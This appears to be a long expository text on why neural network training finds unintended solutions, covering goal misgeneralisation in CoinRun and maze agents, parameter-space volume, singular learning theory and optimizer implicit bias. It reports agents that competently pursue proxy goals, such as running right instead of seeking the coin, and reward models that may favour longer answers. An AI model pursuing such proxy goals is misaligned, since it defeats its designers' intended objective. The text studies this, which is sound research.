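In reinforcement learning, ambiguous data can leave open which goal an agent pursues. CoinRun is a platform game in which the character starts at the far left and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar levels, and put the coin at the far right of every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps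 and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. The reward function was correct and gave no reward for reaching the end of a level without the coin.

The coin is often in the way, so an agent that ignores it still collects it in many levels. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Even this small advantage may have come from avoiding hazards.

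Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels, where running right was no longer a reliable way to earn the reward. Randomising just 2% of the levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the problem, and randomising more reduced it further. This is strong evidence for the ambiguity view, because the reward function stayed the same and only the data changed.

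Training can produce an unintended goal even when some of the data distinguish it from the intended one, if pursuing the unintended goal loses little reward. In another experiment by the same team, agents learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the agents still relied on its location unless the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent earns points for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present in training episodes of 25 steps, and the agent learned to value shields. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples, even though its training had included apples that earned a reward and shields that did not. Training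 on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, solved the problem.

### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which of the possible goals an agent would learn. In each episode, their agents moved through a new small maze towards an object such as a red cross. They earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. An agent would have earned the same reward in training whether it pursued red things, crosses or any object.

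The goals came in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which was one of eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with some mazes containing a second object that had no effect on the reward. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no goal had. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

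The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though this depended on the features. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects. Langosco and colleagues had found an apparently opposite tendency in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

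After the second stage of training, agents still tended to go for objects with the colour or shape of their first goal. If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for red objects and had less effect on their preference for the new shape.

To predict these choices, Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Let w be the list of these ten latent values, and let φ describe an object by a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for every other feature. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where S is a table of numbers that governs how strongly training on one feature affects the value of each feature. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

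exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither. In training with a single object, the term for b drops out. For each stage of training, the method adjusts w by gradient ascent to raise the probability p of reaching the goal. It also adds a bonus, τh(p), where h is the entropy, which is largest when p is ½. The bonus keeps p below 1, and the simulated training settles when the goal's value is 1/τ. The total change in w is then

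w ← w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This moves w to the nearest point at which the goal has the value 1/τ, much as gradient descent took the two-weight network to the nearest perfect fit. In the fitted table, crosses have a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and diamonds 3.5. If w starts at zero and the goal is a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring 25%. The formula also accounts for the weaker effect of a second red goal. An agent that already values red gives some value to a red cross from the start, so the term in round brackets is smaller and w changes less.

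Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, shared by all the agents, and measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared the method with simpler versions on agents left out of the fitting:

| Prediction method | Mismatch on left-out agents | Mismatch on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
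|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The figures in the second column are more impressive because the method predicted the behaviour of agents with two goals without having been fitted to any. On the data used for fitting, it identified the more frequent choice in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

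The method is weakest on the order of training. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's choices considerably if the goals shared a feature, but a version of the method that ignores the order predicts choices almost as well. The method is also limited because it adds separate values for colour and shape. Its mismatch on the full data set was 0.151. No method that adds values this way could have got below 0.125, while one with a free score for every object could have reached 0.092. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one seed per agent, all in toy mazes. The strengths in the table also come from agents already trained and tested, so the method cannot show in advance which features a different kind of network will favour.

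### Whether broad pretraining solves the problem

Most of these networks learned from narrow data. The billions of pictures or pages used to pretrain a larger model probably include cows on beaches, so cues that always occur together in a smaller dataset may sometimes occur separately in the larger one. If so, the problem should lessen as models grow.

Some of the older cases count against this. The pneumonia network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, but ImageNet contains no evidence that a hospital's metal token is irrelevant to pneumonia. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. Its accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, far higher than ResNet-50's, so scale did help. But the copies' accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

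Ambiguous examples can also affect a model after pretraining. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher asked questions such as "What's 6?" Further training by gradient descent did not cause this, because the examples were in the prompt.

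Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. It covered 194 models that match images with text, pretrained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples. One task was to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could both suggest the wrong answer. They scored each model by its lowest accuracy on any combination of car, background and object.

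Larger models were generally better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy, but on the car task the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The amount of training data still mattered on the car task, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did how the data were selected. Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. This is roughly what the ambiguity view predicts, since a larger network does not make the data less ambiguous. But the models trained on different data sets also differed in design. The largest model had only 3.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

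Models that answer questions about pictures have the problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best at the time frequently relied on these patterns. Broad pretraining therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that most methods for aligning language models also work by shaping the training data. Developers show a model examples or ratings of good behaviour, and several solutions may fit those too.

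### What ambiguity leaves unexplained

Ambiguous data explain how the CoinRun agents could learn to run right, but they don't explain why the agents learned this instead of seeking the coin, which would have earned just as much reward in training. If the outcome were random, some seeds should have produced agents that sought the coin, yet Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across seeds.

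The same levels even produced two different rules within a single agent. One output of its network chose actions, and another estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall.

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy goal that is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it depends on simpler features or because it provides more frequent feedback. How easy a solution is to learn depends partly on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that the position of the stars and moons misled a network in which every unit receives the whole image. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut, even when trained on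 the same pictures and labels.

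## The view that parameter-space volume decides what training finds

A third explanation is that training tends to find functions that take up far more of parameter space than others. This would explain why the CoinRun agents learned to run right whatever the random seed, if many more parameter settings make an agent run right than make it seek the coin. On this view, SGD lowers the loss, and the network's design largely determines which low-loss solution it finds.

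### The map from parameters to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use "parameter-function map" to mean the relation between parameter settings and the functions they compute. They estimate a function's volume by drawing parameters at random and counting how often the network computes that function.

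The shares are very unequal even in a network with a single unit. Let the unit take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₀ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of this kind. Suppose all three parameters come from the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Only the direction of (w₀, w₁, w₂) matters, so each function corresponds to a patch on a sphere, and the areas of the patches give the shares:

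| Function | Share of random settings |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 27.7% |
| Always 0 | 27.7% |
| Copy x₁ | 4.8% |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 1.5% |
| 1 only if the inputs differ | 0% |

The unit always outputs 1 if w₀ is positive and large enough to outweigh the other two parameters. A narrower range of settings makes it output 1 only when both inputs are 1, because w₁ and w₂ must together outweigh a negative w₀ while neither does so alone. No setting of a single unit computes the last function.

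### Random sampling with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion random settings would almost certainly all produce different functions.

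In fact some functions came up again and again, and the frequencies varied by as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. The researchers ranked the functions by frequency and found that a simple formula, Zipf's law, fitted the probability of the function with rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7r)

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since even 10 billion samples can cover only about ten of those orders. If the law holds throughout, the 2⁶⁴ most common functions account for about half of all parameter settings but only one in 18 billion billion of the functions.

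All the functions with a high probability were also simple, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity using Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of compressing text. The method splits the list of 128 outputs into "words", and a list with many repeated patterns needs few of them. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the list forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. A function that always gives the same output has a complexity of 7. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

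An upper bound links a function's probability P(f) to its complexity K(f):

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on the function. The bound holds because a common function must have a short description. Anyone who knows the network's design and the sampling distribution could, in principle, work out the probability of every function and give the shortest codes to the most common ones. A function with probability P then needs a code of about log₂(1/P) bits. One that turns up once in 1,000 draws needs only about 10 bits, plus a description of the network.

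The argument requires the map to have a short description. It gives only an upper bound on how common a function can be, so a simple function can still be rare. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the argument also does not prove that a map is biased at all. The evidence for bias in neural networks comes from the sampling.

If the training data fix the output for 118 of the 128 inputs, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions still fit. If training picked at random from all the parameter settings that fit the data, its probability of finding each function would be proportional to that function's volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD does roughly this, which needs to be tested in separate experiments.

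The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers trained on true labels do not give random labels to new images. Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation for wide networks to estimate the probability that random parameters would produce a given set of labels for 10,000 training images. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. A function that gives true labels to the training images and random labels to all others should likewise have a tiny volume.

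### How degenerate directions enlarge the region of low loss

When a network's outputs can take any value, few parameter settings compute exactly the same function, so a more useful measure is the volume of settings whose loss is within a small tolerance, ε, of the minimum. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε gets smaller.

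*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a network that multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is 0. Its loss is w₁²w₂². The loss is zero if either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. If w₁ is zero, w₂ can take any value without changing the output. A direction in which the parameters can move without affecting the loss is called degenerate.

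The next table compares this loss with two others over the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The loss w₁² + w₂² is a bowl with a single perfect solution, and w₁² is a valley in which w₂ has no effect.

| Loss | Share of square with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (bowl) | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 |
| w₁² (valley) | 1% | 0.1% | ½ |
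| w₁²w₂² (cross) | 5.6% | 0.79% | ½ |

When the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the bowl's low-loss region also shrinks by a factor of 100, but the cross's shrinks by a factor of only seven. For small ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. (The cross has an additional logarithmic factor, which makes its region larger than the valley's.) The local learning coefficient is the value of λ for the neighbourhood of one solution.

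λ is d/2 at the bottom of a bowl with d dimensions, and degenerate directions make it smaller. If every solution lay at the bottom of a bowl, all the solutions of a network with 1,209,866 parameters would have the same λ, 604,933, so λ could not make one more likely than another. Differences in λ within a network therefore come from degeneracy. Researchers in this field call a solution with a low λ simple, meaning that fewer of its parameters need precise values.

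### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

Watanabe's theory applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting. It starts with a prior distribution and multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that the setting assigns to the training data. This multiplier is e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the setting's average loss per example, measured as a negative logarithm of probability. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

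Consider the settings around a solution with loss L. If a setting's loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n, its multiplier is negligible compared with the solution's. The settings that count are those within about 1/n of L, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. The region as a whole therefore has a weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its free energy, F, is the negative logarithm of this weight:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

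The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Because nL grows faster with n than λ log n (natural log) does, accuracy matters more with more data.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, while solution B is less accurate but simpler, with a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 10.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
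| 1,000 | 355 | 81 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,315 | B |
| 248,000 | 3,101 | 3,100 | Almost equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 | A |

The two are equal when n / log n = (50 − 10) / (0.012 − 0.010) = 20,000, so n is about 248,000. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. With 240,000 examples, B is more than five million times as probable as A, but with 260,000, A is more than a billion times as probable as B.

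If A and B had the same loss, the posterior would always favour B, by a factor of n⁴⁰. Adding examples that both solutions fit equally well would only increase this factor. *Patterning* (2026) describes the local learning coefficient as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss.

The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as n grows. It omits smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can matter a great deal when n is small. It also describes Bayesian learning rather than SGD, which does not compare regions. Levine calls it a central open question whether this geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

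Some experiments suggest that SGD behaves similarly over time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. In that work, training first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. Treating the number of training steps as n is an analogy, not a theorem.

### A gridworld test of the theory in reinforcement learning

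*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the best achievable average reward minus the policy's average reward. With regret G, the free energy is again approximately nG + λ log n, where n now counts rollouts. The proof assumes that no rollout can earn more than the best policy would earn from the same starting position. This assumption holds, for example, when actions have predictable effects and the network can represent the best policy, but it fails in many games of chance.

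The theory suggests that training should move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Elliott and colleagues tested this by training a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The reward was larger if the mouse arrived sooner. In their main set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The policies went through three stages:

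| Stage | Behaviour | Average estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Between stages, regret fell sharply while the estimate of λ rose sharply. The timing also fits the formula. When Elliott and colleagues reduced the penalty for arriving late, wandering was penalized less, so the gap in regret between the first two stages was smaller. The agents then took longer to reach the second stage, and with some settings they skipped it. The researchers had chosen the settings for the 25 runs because those settings most often produced all three stages.

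The second stage is an unintended solution. If training had stopped there, the agent would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The reward function was correct, and most episodes had the cheese in a random cell, so the data distinguished seeking the corner from seeking the cheese. So neither a faulty objective nor ambiguous data can fully explain this solution.

But the experiment does not show that volume was the cause. SGD might also go from simple policies to complex ones because simple ones are quicker to learn. The third stage is more suggestive, because the estimate of λ gradually fell although the policy hardly changed. A preference for volume would produce this drift, whereas the reward put little pressure on the network to change.

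### Small weights and short programs

Another result connects simplicity with the size of the weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed number, δ. Musat proved that, as K grows, the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a network that computes the function approaches

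δ² × K / log₂ K

Such a network stores information mainly in the positions of its non-zero weights. If there are k of them, each position takes about log₂ k bits to specify, while each value takes only a fixed number. The network therefore holds about k log₂ k bits, so a program of K bits needs about K / log₂ K non-zero weights, or about 50,000 for a program of a million bits.

Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Musat's theorem implies that, with a suitable amount of weight decay, the best possible result of training is close to the best possible compression of the data, but it does not show that SGD finds this result.

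The result is also not about volume. Musat also considered very wide networks of this type with independently drawn random weights. Depending on the distribution of the weights, either almost none of these networks have small weights or almost all of them produce no output. So short programs need not fill most of parameter space, even though small weights can encode them. Weight decay may therefore favour simple functions for reasons unrelated to volume.

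The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any preference among functions counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes K by at most a constant. That constant does not matter in Musat's theorem, where K grows without limit, but it could exceed the whole complexity of a function with 128 outputs. The claim that networks favour simple functions is therefore informative only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity independently of the network, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did with Lempel–Ziv complexity.

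### Predictions about unintended solutions

If several solutions fit the training data equally well, the volume view predicts that training will usually find the one with the largest volume. When the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, almost every random seed should lead to the same solution. This fits how consistently the CoinRun agents behave, but confirming the explanation would require estimating the volume of each rule in that network. On this view, adding more levels with the coin at the far right should not help the agents learn to pursue the coin.

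The view also predicts that training can find an unintended solution that scores slightly worse than the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a network could learn a simple rule that works in most cases instead of learning human values, which may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. Elliott and colleagues suggest that, because length is easier to represent than quality, reward models might similarly learn that people prefer longer answers.

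Training data that give the simpler solution a higher loss should help. In the example above, if the designers change the mixture of training examples so that the difference in loss between A and B rises from 0.002 to 0.02, A overtakes B at about 20,000 examples instead of about 248,000. This is consistent with the CoinRun experiment in which moving the coin in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem.

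If the unintended solution is a loophole with a lower loss than the intended one, more data will not help, because the loophole's advantage in the nL term grows with n. The volume view then predicts only that a complex loophole may take longer to appear. The intended solution may be the simpler one in some tasks and not in others.

### Whether volume depends on how researchers measure it

A common objection is that parameter space has no natural unit of volume. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can leave its function unchanged but make the region around a solution wider in some directions and narrower in others. The region may also be infinite, because if a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the output.

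In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) avoid infinite volumes by defining a region's volume as the probability that starting weights, drawn at random from the distribution the designers use, fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of drawing weights that are near the trained ones and give almost the same predictions. The estimate covers only this one region and excludes, for example, copies of the network with its units in a different order.

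Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers, one of which they had trained to fit its training images but do badly on a separate set. This classifier ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume view predicts, although it had the larger volume for much of training. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

The choice of distribution still matters. In the one-unit network, drawing w₀ from a distribution ten times as wide as that of the other two parameters raises the share of settings with a constant output from 55% to 94%, though constant functions are the most common in both cases. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the distribution made little difference to the pattern of frequencies in their seven-input network, but it mattered more when they used volume to calculate upper limits on the error rates of image classifiers. The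 variance of the weights after training was about a tenth of what they had assumed, and with the smaller value the calculated limits were above 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

The local learning coefficient is less vulnerable to the objection. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that it does not depend on how researchers parametrize the network. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates stretches or squeezes small regions by a limited factor, which changes the volume but not the exponent λ. With finite data, such factors still affect when one solution overtakes another. If a different prior favoured solution A by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, A would overtake B at about 193,000 examples instead of 248,000.

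Using the starting distribution gives volume a definite meaning, but training moves the weights away from where they started, so many runs can end in a region where few began. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This share would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, but it would depend on the optimizer as well as the network.

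## The view that the path of the optimizer decides what training finds

A fourth explanation is that the solution depends on how the optimizer moves through parameter space. The starting weights, step size, gradient noise and update rule can all affect which of several perfect solutions a run reaches. Researchers call the resulting tendency toward certain solutions the optimizer's implicit bias, because it isn't part of the loss. If this view is right, designers can remove an unintended solution, or introduce a new one, without changing the network, the data or the objective.

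### Changing only the update rule

In the two-weight example, gradient descent took 99% of the network's output from the background, because the larger feature produced a larger gradient. Sign descent ignores the size of each entry in the gradient and uses only its sign:

w ← w − η sign(∇L(w))

The gradient there is (e, 10e). Both entries have the same sign, so the two weights now rise together from (0, 0). If the step size shrinks towards the end, they stop at (1/11, 1/11). The background then supplies 10/11 (91%) of the output. The output on (1, −10) is −0.82 instead of −0.98, so changing the update rule weakens the shortcut but does not remove it.

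Adam resembles sign descent because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Wilson and colleagues prove that the two sometimes reach exactly the same solution. Let X be the table of training inputs, one per row, and y the list of targets. If some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) fits the data perfectly, Adam started from zero converges to it. Here Xᵀy is (1, 10), so its signs are (1, 1), and Adam also ends at (1/11, 1/11).

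Equal steps can do harm in other problems, so neither Adam nor gradient descent is safer in general. In the larger problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed, one feature always equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and two more features are always 1. Each positive example also has one feature of its own, and each negative example has five. When most training examples are positive, Adam gives every feature a weight of the same size, ¼. A new example has none of the individual features from training, so the output is ¼ × (label + 2). That is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one, and the model classifies both as positive. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, gradient descent gives the label feature a weight of 0.97 and each constant feature 0.01, because every training example pushes the weight on the label feature the same way, while the pushes on the constant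 features largely cancel out. It classifies all new examples correctly.

### Which minima SGD can stay at

The step size and the noise matter even with a fixed update rule, because SGD cannot stay at every minimum. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, worked out when it can. Suppose a network fits every training example perfectly, and let x be its distance from that minimum along one direction. Close to the minimum, the loss on example i is about ½aᵢx², where aᵢ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upwards. An SGD step on that example alone gives

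x ← (1 − ηaᵢ)x

On average over the random choice of example, x² is therefore multiplied by the mean of (1 − ηaᵢ)². If a is the mean of the curvatures and s their standard deviation, the mean of aᵢ² is a² + s², and the multiplier is

1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + s²) = (1 − ηa)² + η²s²

The minimum is stable for SGD if this is at most 1. Full-batch descent, which uses all the examples at every step, requires only (1 − ηa)² ≤ 1, or equivalently a ≤ 2/η.

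With a step size η of 0.1 and a mean curvature a of 10, full-batch descent reaches the minimum in one step because 1 − ηa is zero. But if the standard deviation s of the curvature across examples is 12, each step of SGD multiplies the mean squared distance from the minimum by 0.01 × 144 = 1.44. This would happen, for example, if 41% of the training examples had a curvature of 24.4 and the rest had none. A step on a curved example overshoots and leaves the weights 1.44 times as far away on the other side, while a step on any other example doesn't move them. SGD therefore leaves this minimum even though the loss there is zero. With two examples in each batch, the multiplier falls to about 0.72, so SGD stays near the minimum.

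In a real network, the limit of 2/η applies to the direction of largest curvature. Wu, Ma and E trained a network with 898,510 parameters on 1,000 pictures of clothing, using full batches. With step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the largest curvature at the end averaged 39.3, 19.6 and 3.9, just under the limits of 40, 20 and 4. The larger steps found flatter solutions that the smaller steps did not reach. The researchers suggest that sharp minima may be much more numerous than flat ones, which amounts to a volume argument about the solutions that are stable at a given step size.

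They then restarted training from one of these solutions with smaller batches. For a batch of B examples, the largest permitted spread is about √B/η, which is 10 for single examples and 20 for batches of four. The solution had a spread of 45.2, and SGD left it in both cases, as predicted. Accuracy on new pictures rose only slightly, from 80.0% to 80.7% with single examples and to 80.4% with batches of four.

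Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, explain why SGD escapes so quickly. The noise in SGD is concentrated in the steep directions and grows with the loss, so each push away from a minimum makes the next one stronger. In their experiments, SGD moved networks from a sharp minimum to a region of high loss in ten steps. They also prove that at any minimum where SGD can stay, the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures is at most about √B/η, however large the network is.

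Both analyses assume a squared-error loss. With the loss most classifiers use, the curvature approaches zero as the fit becomes perfect, and the approximation no longer holds.

### How noise can simplify a network

Noise can pull weights towards a value as well as push them away. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The weight grows by 5% per step on average, but one step of each kind leaves it 10% smaller. In a typical run it therefore shrinks towards zero, and a few runs with very large growth account for the rising average. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, argue that something similar happens to whole units of a neural network.

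If all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, then with most common nonlinearities their gradients are zero on every example, so SGD leaves them at zero. If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. In either case, the network works like a smaller one. Near such a state, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it, as in the multiplication example, and this can pull the weights into it.

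The attraction can be strong enough to raise the training loss. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight whose loss is

L(w) = ¼(w² − μ)²

The loss is zero at w = √μ and w = −√μ, with a peak between them at w = 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of ζ times w, the weight collapses to the peak when ζ² is greater than 2μ. With μ = 1, if ζ exceeds about 1.41, a weight that starts at a perfect solution ends at zero, where the loss is ¼. The calculation treats SGD as a continuous process and assumes that the noise persists at the minimum. When a network fits every example perfectly, the noise disappears, so the collapse must happen before then or depend on another source of noise, such as inconsistent labels.

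Chen and colleagues found signs of collapse in two standard image classifiers. After training, many units had nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights as others in their layer, and larger step sizes usually left fewer distinct units. They also delayed cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01. Although accuracy had already levelled off, a later cut led to higher final accuracy on new images, and the networks had fewer distinct units by the time of the cut.

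Their analysis of a simple linear network suggests why. While the step size η is large, the network does not learn any pattern in the data whose strength is below ηζ²/2. After the step size is cut, the strongest of the suppressed patterns recover first. Suppressing weak patterns helps if they are accidents of the training sample. But only a pattern's strength determines whether it falls below the threshold, so by the same reasoning SGD would also suppress a weak pattern that the designers wanted the network to use.

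### Progress outside the steepest directions

The loss typically has a few very steep directions and many shallow ones. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the steepest directions, and suggested that learning might happen there. If so, researchers could study those few directions to explain which solution SGD finds.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by removing part of each update. They trained small image and text classifiers until the gradient lay mostly in the steepest directions, counting one direction per class. The loss stopped falling when they then restricted the updates to those directions. When they instead removed those directions, which made up most of each update, training worked as well as before.

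Song and colleagues propose that SGD bounces between the walls of a narrow valley while it moves slowly along the floor. Suppose the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), where x is the distance across the valley and y is the distance along it. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost straight across, even though y contributes 0.125 to the loss and x only 0.05. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the floor, and the steep walls turn each small displacement into a large gradient. When Song and colleagues switched to full batches, the gradient quickly turned to point along the valley.

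Two other papers are consistent with this account. *BSFA* (2025) reports that changing the size of the updates in the shallow directions markedly affected training speed, while changing it in the steep directions had little effect. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training often diverged at larger step sizes when the steep directions were removed from the start. The steep directions thus seem to matter mainly for stability, while the weights approach a solution along the shallow ones.

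The experiments of Song and colleagues also show a limit to what noise can explain. With small steps, SGD and full-batch descent followed almost the same path, even though noise dominated the individual gradients. Noise probably has a much larger effect on which solution SGD finds when the steps are large.

### Whether flat minima generalise better

The stability results explain why SGD with large steps and small batches ends at flat minima, but they do not show that flat minima are better. The usual argument for flatness, which goes back to the 1990s, is that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so the network has a shorter description and should be less likely to have memorised its data.

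*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known objection. It uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, which also complicates the measurement of volume. Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ learns to output 1 for an input of 1. At any perfect fit, the curvature in the steepest direction is w₁² + w₂². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they do equally well on new data, but their curvatures are 2 and about 100.

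The objection defeats the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly. It weakens the stability argument less, because that argument is about where SGD can stay. With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20, so gradient descent can stay at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Rescaling can also flatten a minimum only so far. If the unit has to output m for an input of 1, then w₁w₂ = m and the curvature is at least 2m, so at this step size gradient descent cannot settle at any version of the unit if m is above 10. The step size can rule out some functions entirely, as well as particular ways of encoding others.

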